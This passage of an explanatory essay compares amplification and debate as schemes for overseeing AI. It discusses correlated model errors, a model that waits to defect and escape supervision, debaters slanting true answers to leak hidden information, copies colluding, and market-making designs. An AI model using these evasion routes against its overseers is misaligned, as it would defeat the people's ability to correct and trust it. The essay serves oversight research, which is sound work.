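If each model accepts 20% of the false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 20% when their errors are identical (ρ = 1).

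Choosing models from different families helps little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between families than within them (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With a different type of classifier, that share was slightly higher between families than within them (8.9% against 8.4%). Improving the second model's accuracy may help more than making it less similar to the first.

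Adding more models runs into a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On this test and two others, the corresponding figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, which may have favoured the people.

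Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more errors.

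Goel and colleagues found that model judges favour models that make the same mistakes they do, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. A model judging a debate might therefore miss the same flaws as the debaters.

Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they can ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers agreed on were false. This check alone could establish that at least 11% were false. The check can't detect an error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true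 one.

Debate can make better use of whatever differences remain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote overrules a lone model with the right answer, but that model could win a debate with a good argument, provided that it is one of the debaters and the judge can follow the argument.

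Discussion without opposition may just spread a mistake. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) classifies 100 failures in systems whose agents discuss a question and then combine their answers. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up but the system didn't select it. Debate rewards Bob for finding errors that he would otherwise miss, so the correlations between models that answer separately may overstate the problem for debate.

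But no reward will help Bob find a kind of corrosion that the model has never learned about, and in the basic game the judge hears only what the debaters bring up. In amplification, the person who splits the question might still ask whether anyone has looked inside the cables. People's mistakes also seem to vary more than models' mistakes do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on forecasting questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. This gives amplification an advantage while a person writes the subquestions, but the advantage may disappear once a second model imitates that person.

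### A model that waits to defect

A model might also answer honestly about every bridge until it finds a case where a lie would let it escape supervision. Irving and colleagues described the dilemma this creates for debate. The system is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if the game can correct a debater who suddenly becomes very dishonest. But if the system is safe only because the debaters have stayed honest, it probably can't correct such a debater.

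Developers who see only honest debates also can't tell whether the game would correct a lie, and Bob may have forgotten how to expose one. Even a good opponent would respond too late if one successful attack freed the model from its supervisors. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that watching for early attacks would not prevent this.

Practice against dishonest debaters might help, but it carries a risk. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of debate in which debaters can inspect each other's internal workings and win by showing that the other is deceptive. To learn this, they would need examples of deception, and producing those examples would seem to require the deceptive models that developers are trying to avoid. Developers also can't forbid all deception, because one debater, Bob, has to defend the second most likely answer whether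 or not he believes it.

For amplification, Hubinger suggests that each time developers update the model that the person consults, the person uses an earlier version to inspect the new one. This inspection has to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start to hide the signs. It may be easier to check whether the model picks answers by comparing them with a fixed standard, such as what the tree would say, or by predicting their consequences. A model that ignores consequences has no reason to wait for a better moment to defect.

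The inspector may not share a goal that the new model has just acquired. But if Alice and Bob are copies of a model that wants to defect, both may recognise the opportunity, and Bob may prefer to help Alice. Distillation could still produce a model more capable than the inspector, and even a stronger inspector might miss some of what a weaker model hides.

The random audits in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* rely on the threat of severe punishment, which can't deter a model that predicts that its first defection will end the audits.

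Debate can respond sooner if developers keep running debates while people use the system, as Buhl and colleagues proposed in their safety case. Bob can then challenge an answer before anyone acts on it. An amplified model answers alone after training unless the audits continue.

### True answers chosen for their side effects

Every answer about the bridge could be true and still mislead people about something else, such as whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue call winning the debate the debater's task objective, and any further effect it wants to have on the judge its latent objective. They write the debater's total score as

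U = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is its success at the task, Ψ is its success at the latent objective, and λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective. If many arguments would win the debate, it can choose the one with the best side effects at little or no cost.

Even the choice between correct answers can convey information. In one example, someone searches a long list for any marked entry. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list if a hidden fact is true, and one-quarter are if it is false. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but finding one in the second half triples the odds that the hidden fact is true. A searcher who knows the fact can make the hint stronger by looking in one half more often.

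Their main result sets a minimum on how much a debater reveals about a hidden fact by shifting each reported probability up or down by Δ. After T rounds, the debater has revealed an amount of information at least proportional to Δ²T, up to a ceiling set by how uncertain the fact was at the start.

The rules tolerate only tiny shifts. If the final answer is only moderately sensitive to each report (K = 1 in the rules of doubly-efficient debate), shifts smaller than 1/2,400 barely affect the debater's chance of winning. With shifts of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. An ordinary debate would reveal little in this way, but would give the debater much more freedom to choose words and evidence.

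Bob normally has no reason to object, because a hint about maintenance doesn't change who wins. A challenge can even reveal the hidden fact. An honest report is the number of positive samples divided by the total, so the judge can usually tell from a disputed report which way the debater shifted it.

Suppose Bob may challenge the average shift over the last W rounds. In the same setting, he can then catch steady shifts of at least 1/(150√W), so the window has to cover 256 rounds to catch the shifts that the ordinary rules tolerate. By the paper's formulas, the judge would then need about 11 billion human verdicts to settle one challenge, compared with 20 million under the ordinary rules. A debater could presumably also avoid the check by shifting up in some rounds and down in others, in a pattern that an informed reader could decode.

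*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a similar worry about amplification. An overseer may approve of many ways of reasoning, and a system that chooses among them could lead the overseer to almost any conclusion without meaning to manipulate anyone. In the FAQ's extreme example, an assistant that reasons only in ways its user approves of accidentally persuades the user to become a suicide bomber.

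The FAQ calls this potentially severe but not fatal. A clever human assistant could have the same effect, and Christiano's plan doesn't try to prevent it. The more rational people are, the fewer conclusions such reasoning can lead them to. The FAQ also assumes that a thorough evaluation would catch deliberate manipulation. Holland, Zhu and Xue's work gives a reason to doubt this, because each shifted report can look accurate by itself.

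A tree offers some protection because each worker controls little. The worker who counts broken wires may not know that anyone will ask who neglected the bridge, and it can't choose what other workers report. But copies of one model could all slant their reports the same way without communicating, for instance by mentioning rust before storm damage. Hubinger also describes how a model that learns to predict what the person in the tree will say might give that person simpler, less useful answers, because those answers make the person easier to predict.

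### Six faults compared

The table adds two faults from earlier sections: harm spread over individually harmless steps, and flaws that nobody can locate. Its last column gives inferences from the arguments and experiments, not results from a direct comparison.

| Fault | In amplification | In debate | Which scheme notices first, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive message reaches a worker or judge | The worker may pass on the conclusion without the evidence | Bob can read the same message and answer it | Debate, because Bob gains by objecting. He may be too late if the message takes control of the judge at once |
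| Every copy shares a blind spot | All the workers miss the problem, so voting doesn't help | Neither debater mentions the problem | Amplification, while a real person writes the subquestions. Otherwise probably neither |
| The model waits to defect | A person inspects each new model with help from an earlier one | Bob can challenge answers during use, but he may defect too | Amplification before release, if the inspection works. Debate during use, if Bob still opposes Alice |
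| True answers have harmful side effects | Each worker has little influence, but copies may lean the same way | Bob has no reason to object if the verdict stays the same | Neither by default. Debate can notice some steady shifts if Bob may challenge the average |
| Harm is spread over innocent steps | Each worker sees only a harmless part | Bob can examine the whole plan and describe its effects | Debate, because Bob can see the whole and gains by exposing the harm, if the judge's question covers it |
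| Nobody can locate the flaw | Workers may combine wrong answers without any sign of trouble | Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step to attack | Debate, because Bob may at least suspect an error. Under the original rules he can still lose |

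## Can one design have both protections?

A design with both protections would need workers whose time, input or aims stay limited, and an opponent who can find their mistakes and is rewarded for exposing them. Most proposals start with either amplification or debate and add a feature from the other.

### An adversary who asks the questions

Irving and colleagues suggested training amplification's questioner against its answerer. The questioner would earn a reward for helping the checker reveal inconsistencies in the answers, instead of copying the subquestions people ask.

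Suppose the tree for the bridge contains about a million subanswers, and one at the bottom is wrong. Developers who check 1,000 at random have about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. A questioner who can tell which of two branches contains the error would reach it in 20 steps. An adversarial questioner also removes debate's advantage in the 64-city example, because it can name a city that beats the answerer's choice.

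The answerer can still handle one subquestion at a time, but the questioner has to read more than one worker's report to notice, for example, that one worker reported 40 broken wires and another reported none. The questioner also writes the questions that workers read. In ordinary amplification, those questions imitate a well-meaning person's, which is one reason to expect them to be harmless. A questioner trained to win might learn to write questions that confuse an honest worker if that made the worker's answers look inconsistent.

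*A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, which Hubinger wrote after a conversation with Irving and Shlegeris, also adds a debate-like adversary to amplification. The adversary learns to predict how wrong the model will be, while the model still learns to approximate HCH. Because it predicts errors instead of arguing to win, the adversary has less reason to manipulate anyone, but it doesn't produce an explanation that a person could check.

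### Debate between amplified models

Hubinger proposed a fuller combination in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* in 2020. Each debater is an amplified model, meaning a person who can consult the model, although the model can sometimes answer alone to save the person's time. Training repeats these steps:

1. Developers draw a question from the training set.
2. The amplified model writes an argument, including what it thinks the answer is.
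3. The developers add the argument to a shared history, with a record of how the amplified model produced it. The record is detailed enough for someone to inspect the model's internal workings.
4. The amplified model decides whether the latest argument is a sufficient answer. If not, the other side writes the next argument.
5. Once the debate stops, the amplified model judges whether the odd-numbered or even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
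6. The model trains on three signals: a reward for winning or a penalty for losing, a penalty for behaviour that the amplified model considers potentially catastrophic, and a measure of how far its own outputs differ from the amplified model's.

The simplest way to combine imitation and debate is to take a weighted sum:

total loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × debate loss.

Training lowers this total. If w is 1, training teaches the model only to imitate the amplified system, and with perfect training it would approach HCH. If w is 0, training teaches the model only to win debates. Developers can change w gradually during training, which Hubinger calls annealing. Hubinger expected them to usually want to fade out the debate loss, because it is easier to understand what HCH would do than what would win debates.

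Fading out the debate loss gives the model the two protections one after the other. By the end of training, when the model is most capable, the opponent no longer affects what it learns. Stopping every debate after one argument also removes the opponent, leaving pure amplification. Hubinger hoped that longer debates would occur only when amplification was giving poor answers. But the amplified model decides whether the first answer is good enough, so if it accepts a wrong answer, no opponent gets to reply.

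Developers could instead keep both losses, rewarding the model for winning as long as it stays within a fixed distance of HCH. The safety of this version depends on how they measure distance and how much harm a small departure can do. For example, changing "safe" to "unsafe" in an answer about a bridge adds only two letters but reverses the answer's meaning.

Rohin Shah doubted that the combined design would keep debate's main benefit. The case for debate assumes that training reaches the equilibrium of a game in which both players try to win. In Hubinger's design, people help write the arguments, and they don't behave like players in such a game.

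Shah illustrated the problem with an adviser who tells a person what to play in rock-paper-scissors. The person dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock instead a third of the time. The best strategy is for the person to play each move equally often, so the adviser has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. An adviser trained to win would learn these proportions.

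An adviser trained by imitation would instead copy the person's balanced play and recommend each move a third of the time, and the person would then play paper in only 22% of games. If the adviser kept copying the person's latest play, the share of paper would fall by a third each round and drop below 5% by the fifth. The imitation loss and the debate loss can therefore favor different recommendations from the same model.

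Hubinger replied that the debate was still a zero-sum game with self-play. He mostly wanted the procedure to end in amplification, so he wasn't very worried if the debate equilibrium changed somewhat. If developers faded out imitation instead, he expected the model and the amplified model to become nearly identical, which would restore the equilibrium. In Shah's example, the person would have to start passing on the advice unchanged. This is a reasonable answer about where training should end, but it is less reassuring about how effective the opponent would be during training.

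Another commenter wasn't sure that the reward would teach the two sides to oppose each other. If a right answer convinces the judge, the model may learn to give it on both odd and even turns. A weak model might also never settle on an answer, so the debate would never stop.

### Rewarding a worker for winning

Imitation was meant to give workers no stake in the final answer. A worker that counts the bridge's broken wires reports 40 because a careful person would. If the worker also earns a reward when Alice wins, and Alice says the bridge is safe, it has a reason to report 30 whenever Bob is unlikely to check.

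Hubinger recognised that training a model to change what a person does could encourage it to deceive the person and make oversight harder. Such training could also make the model less myopic, because even a partial reward for an answer's later effects gives the model a reason to plan for them. But Hubinger also thought the training could make the model easier to oversee, because a model that has to help a person perform well must learn to present information in a way people can use.

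Lowering the weight on winning doesn't solve the problem, because the same model plays both sides. A smaller reward gives Alice's workers less reason to slant their reports, but it also gives Bob less reason to look for slanted ones. Developers could instead train the workers by imitation and reward only the opponent for winning, an arrangement close to the adversarial questioner. This would keep the workers' aims limited, but not the opponent's.

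### Cutting a debate into small pieces

Developers could also start from debate and add limits. Irving and colleagues proposed short statements. They also imagined a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three consecutive ones at a time, so she would check 98 overlapping groups of three.

In theory, this judge can still settle every problem in PSPACE, as long as the length of each statement grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Similarly, a beginner can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But Irving and colleagues thought this kind of judging was less natural and might lead to more mistakes.

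These limits apply only to what the debaters say and what the judge reads, so Alice can still plan all 100 statements in advance. To limit the debaters' aims, Irving and colleagues considered using a different pair of agents at each step. The judge would decide separately whether Alice₁ or Bob₁ did better, then Alice₂ or Bob₂, and so on, so Alice₇ would have no reason to defend a lie that Alice₂ told.

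This makes the debaters more like the independent workers in amplification, but it makes the judge's task harder, much as a beginner can tell who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. The game theory is harder too. Computers can efficiently find an equilibrium between two opposed players, but nobody knows an efficient general method for games with more players. Giving every Alice the same score would turn the design back into an ordinary debate, in which all the Alices have a stake in the same answer.

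Separate rewards might also make Bob less effective. In the debate about prime numbers, he needs about ten rounds to corner Alice. If his reward depends on a single round, he gains from a good challenge only if the judge can recognise it before it has exposed anything.

### Market making

Later in 2020, Hubinger proposed a different game in *AI safety via market making*. It replaces the debaters with a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question such as whether the bridge is safe to reopen, training works as follows:

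1. The predictor estimates the probability that a person will answer yes at the end.
2. The adversary writes a message intended to move this estimate as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the message and makes a new estimate. The adversary then writes another message, and this continues until the estimate settles or the steps run out.
4. The person considers the messages and gives a final answer. The predictor's score depends on how well its estimates anticipated this answer, and the adversary's on how far each message moved the estimate.

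The adversary might cite a report of cracks and move the estimate from 70% to 30%. It could then point out that the report concerned another bridge and move the estimate back to 65%. The adversary therefore gains by exposing its own earlier lies. An estimate that stops moving suggests that no further argument would change the person's mind. Developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The name comes from prediction markets, where a market maker sets prices and traders profit by anticipating how they will move.

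The design is meant to limit each model's aims to its score for the current step. A far-sighted adversary could release information in tiny pieces to collect more reward. For this reason, Christiano had rejected Katja Grace's earlier proposal to pay a liar for information that changed the buyer's mind. Hubinger considered the need for short-sighted models an advantage, because he expected it to be easier to check that a model doesn't plan beyond one step than to check where its planning stops. Debaters would need the second kind of check, since they have to plan within a debate but must not plan across debates.

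Shah thought market making would answer fewer questions than debate, because the person has to reach the right conclusion from the messages alone. Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbers, and each message can add only two numbers. Debaters can expose a false total in about ten rounds by halving the disputed part of the list each round. In market making, the person would need 1,023 messages without help.

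Hubinger's solution was to let the adversary quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. For example, the adversary could quote the predictor's totals for the first and second halves of the list, and the person would only have to add the two. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the adversary can expose any mistake about the full list.

But the quoted question may not be easier. In Shah's example, the adversary defends the claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends that answer by quoting the predictor's claim that 8 − 5 = 2. Both claims are false, but each follows from the other. Shah showed that amplification has the same weakness. A worker who has to calculate 100 + 100 asks for 2 × 100, and the next worker asks for 100 + 100. The last worker can't ask anyone else and answers 150, which the others pass back up.

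Hubinger agreed that amplification also needs questions to become smaller, and thought a person could ensure this, at least in theory. Shah didn't expect people to manage it in practice, although he thought it plausible that some other argument would usually break the circle.

Debate has an advantage here because it shows the judge a whole path of arguments, and an opponent can point out a circle short enough to fit in the transcript. For longer circles, another commenter suggested making debaters pay to pursue a point. A debater who keeps paying without reaching a claim the judge can settle would lose.

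Shah also doubted that training would settle on the truth. Suppose a person has to estimate how many of 1,000 coins came up heads but has time to see only ten. The person counts half of the unseen coins as heads, so each coin the adversary reveals changes the estimate by half a head. If the predictor gave the final answer immediately, the adversary would earn nothing. By revealing random coins only some of the time, the adversary can keep the predictor uncertain and continue to earn rewards.

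Hubinger answered that an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he needed if it considers how its habits shape the predictor's training. When Shah asked how to train one that is, Hubinger suggested checking the models' internal workings during training, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work. Shah thought researchers could prove convergence for debate, and expected they could also prove it for imitative amplification in the coin example. He guessed that market making would fail even with unlimited data.

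*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to other kinds of decisions. Copies of one model take turns adding information. Afterwards, each copy receives a reward based on how much its contribution improved the person's decision, judged in light of everything the copies revealed.

Waiting until the end matters because a true statement can mislead. In one example, the initial estimate of an event's probability is 10%. One fact raises it to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. If a model earned its reward immediately under a logarithmic scoring rule, it would earn log 4 for revealing only the first fact and log 2 for revealing both, so withholding the second fact would double its reward. Under the new rules, another copy of the model can earn a reward by supplying that fact.

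Each copy earns a reward only for its own contribution, so it has no direct stake in defending the others. But the game isn't zero-sum, and any fixed number of copies could collude to increase their total reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope that the possibility of another copy joining and exposing the scheme will prevent this. That protection is weaker if every copy has learned to collude.

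They proved that at equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others say nothing. But this may not be the best information. In another example, revealing the truth would improve the decision, but an argument that takes little effort to make appears to refute it, and answering that argument would take 100 times as much effort as the decision is worth. The first copy therefore does not reveal the truth.

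### A local task for the judge

The newer debate protocols already give the judge a local task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that makes a large change to a program. A second system reviews the code and says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends its code by tracing what the function does. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company uses a different version. The human judge then only has to check which version is installed.

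This task is as narrow as many in an amplification tree, but the debaters' work is broader. One debater wrote the whole change, and the other had to understand enough of it to steer the debate towards the disputed version. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent can choose a subclaim partly by chance, but the first debater still has to work out how to split the claim and answer the parts. Neither protocol limits how long the debaters think. The honest strategies in these protocols protect the judge from wrong conclusions but don't make the debaters harmless.

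Developers could limit what the debaters read, but some harm is visible only when the work is seen as a whole. Li and colleagues mention that an AI system doing social-science research might calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and report only the most surprising. Suppose it tests 200 subgroups with no real effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. About ten results will look significant by chance. An opponent who sees all 200 tests could explain why the reported result means little, but one who sees only that result could repeat the calculation and find no mistake.

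The same problem affects a judge who sees three statements at a time. If a dishonest debater claims that 100 coin tosses all came up heads, each group of three looks ordinary, because three heads in a row happen one time in eight.

Developers could limit what the workers and the judge can read while letting the opponent read everything. The opponent could then still notice harm spread across harmless-looking steps, but at least one powerful model would be outside the locality protection.

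### When both protections fail

Even if a design keeps both protections, the benefit depends on how often they fail together. Suppose each fails in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they always have the same cause, both fail in 10%, and the second protection adds nothing.

If the two protections sometimes fail for the same reason, much of the benefit of combining them can be lost. Suppose each protection fails in 10% of cases, and half of those failures come from a single fault that always defeats both. If the remaining failures are independent, both protections fail together in about 5.3% of cases, compared with 1% if all failures were independent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the failure rates.

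Both protections depend on a person who can recognise the truth once someone has questioned or refuted a lie. A false belief about bridges could mislead both the person who combines the answers and the person who judges the debate.

The protections may also depend on the same model, so a serious fault in that model could affect every check. In Hubinger's synthesis, the amplified model writes the arguments, decides when to stop, chooses the winner and checks for catastrophic behaviour. In his market-making design, a person oversees both the predictor and the adversary with the predictor's help.

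Training could also make both protections fail together. Irving and colleagues warn that training could be unsafe even if debate would eventually reach an honest equilibrium, and that debate doesn't address how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A model that waits to defect could choose cases in which it expects both protections to fail, so a low average rate of joint failure would be little reassurance.

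### Tests of combined designs

Researchers could isolate the effect of each protection by running the same model on the same tasks in four conditions: limited workers with and without an opponent, and unlimited workers with and without one. None of the 2025 and 2026 tests described here does this.

Most debate experiments compare debate with consultancy, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes, so they vary only whether there is an opponent. The later experiments by Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also tested what a critic contributes, but they didn't split the work among limited workers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has models criticise one another's criticisms in a single chain, without opposed rewards, so it doesn't combine the two protections either.

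*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed amplification and market making among the methods that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The following month, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reported a test of market making on benchmark questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both the predictor and the adversary. It made up to ten predictions and stopped early if the last three were within 0.2 of one another.

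The Qwen models' accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points across the five question sets. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5. One model, gpt-oss-20b, became less accurate on four of the five sets.

These figures compare the model's final answer with its first, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Gho and colleagues gave the models instructions without training them on the game's rewards, and assumed both models would act in good faith. So the results don't show whether training would keep the adversary short-sighted, or whether the method would work against a deceptive one.

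*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) comes closer to combining separate workers with opposition. It describes a system for finding limitations that a scientific paper doesn't mention. Five sceptics with different perspectives work in separate branches and can't see one another's claims. Each sceptic supports a criticism with a quotation, an advocate for the paper argues against the criticism, and the sceptic then revises or withdraws it. The branches come together only in a final review.

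The separation is meant to stop early claims from crowding out other perspectives, and the advocate is meant to remove weak criticisms. The system stops after one level of branching because deeper trees found only a few more limitations and substantially reduced precision, the share of reported limitations that were correct. This is a reason for caution about combining deep trees with debate, but the task was scientific criticism, and no worker or advocate was trying to cause harm.

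Ought tested how people evaluate a short, structured argument about a film review when each person sees only a small part of it. A reader commenting on a summary that the researcher Owain Evans posted wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that they could find no later update.
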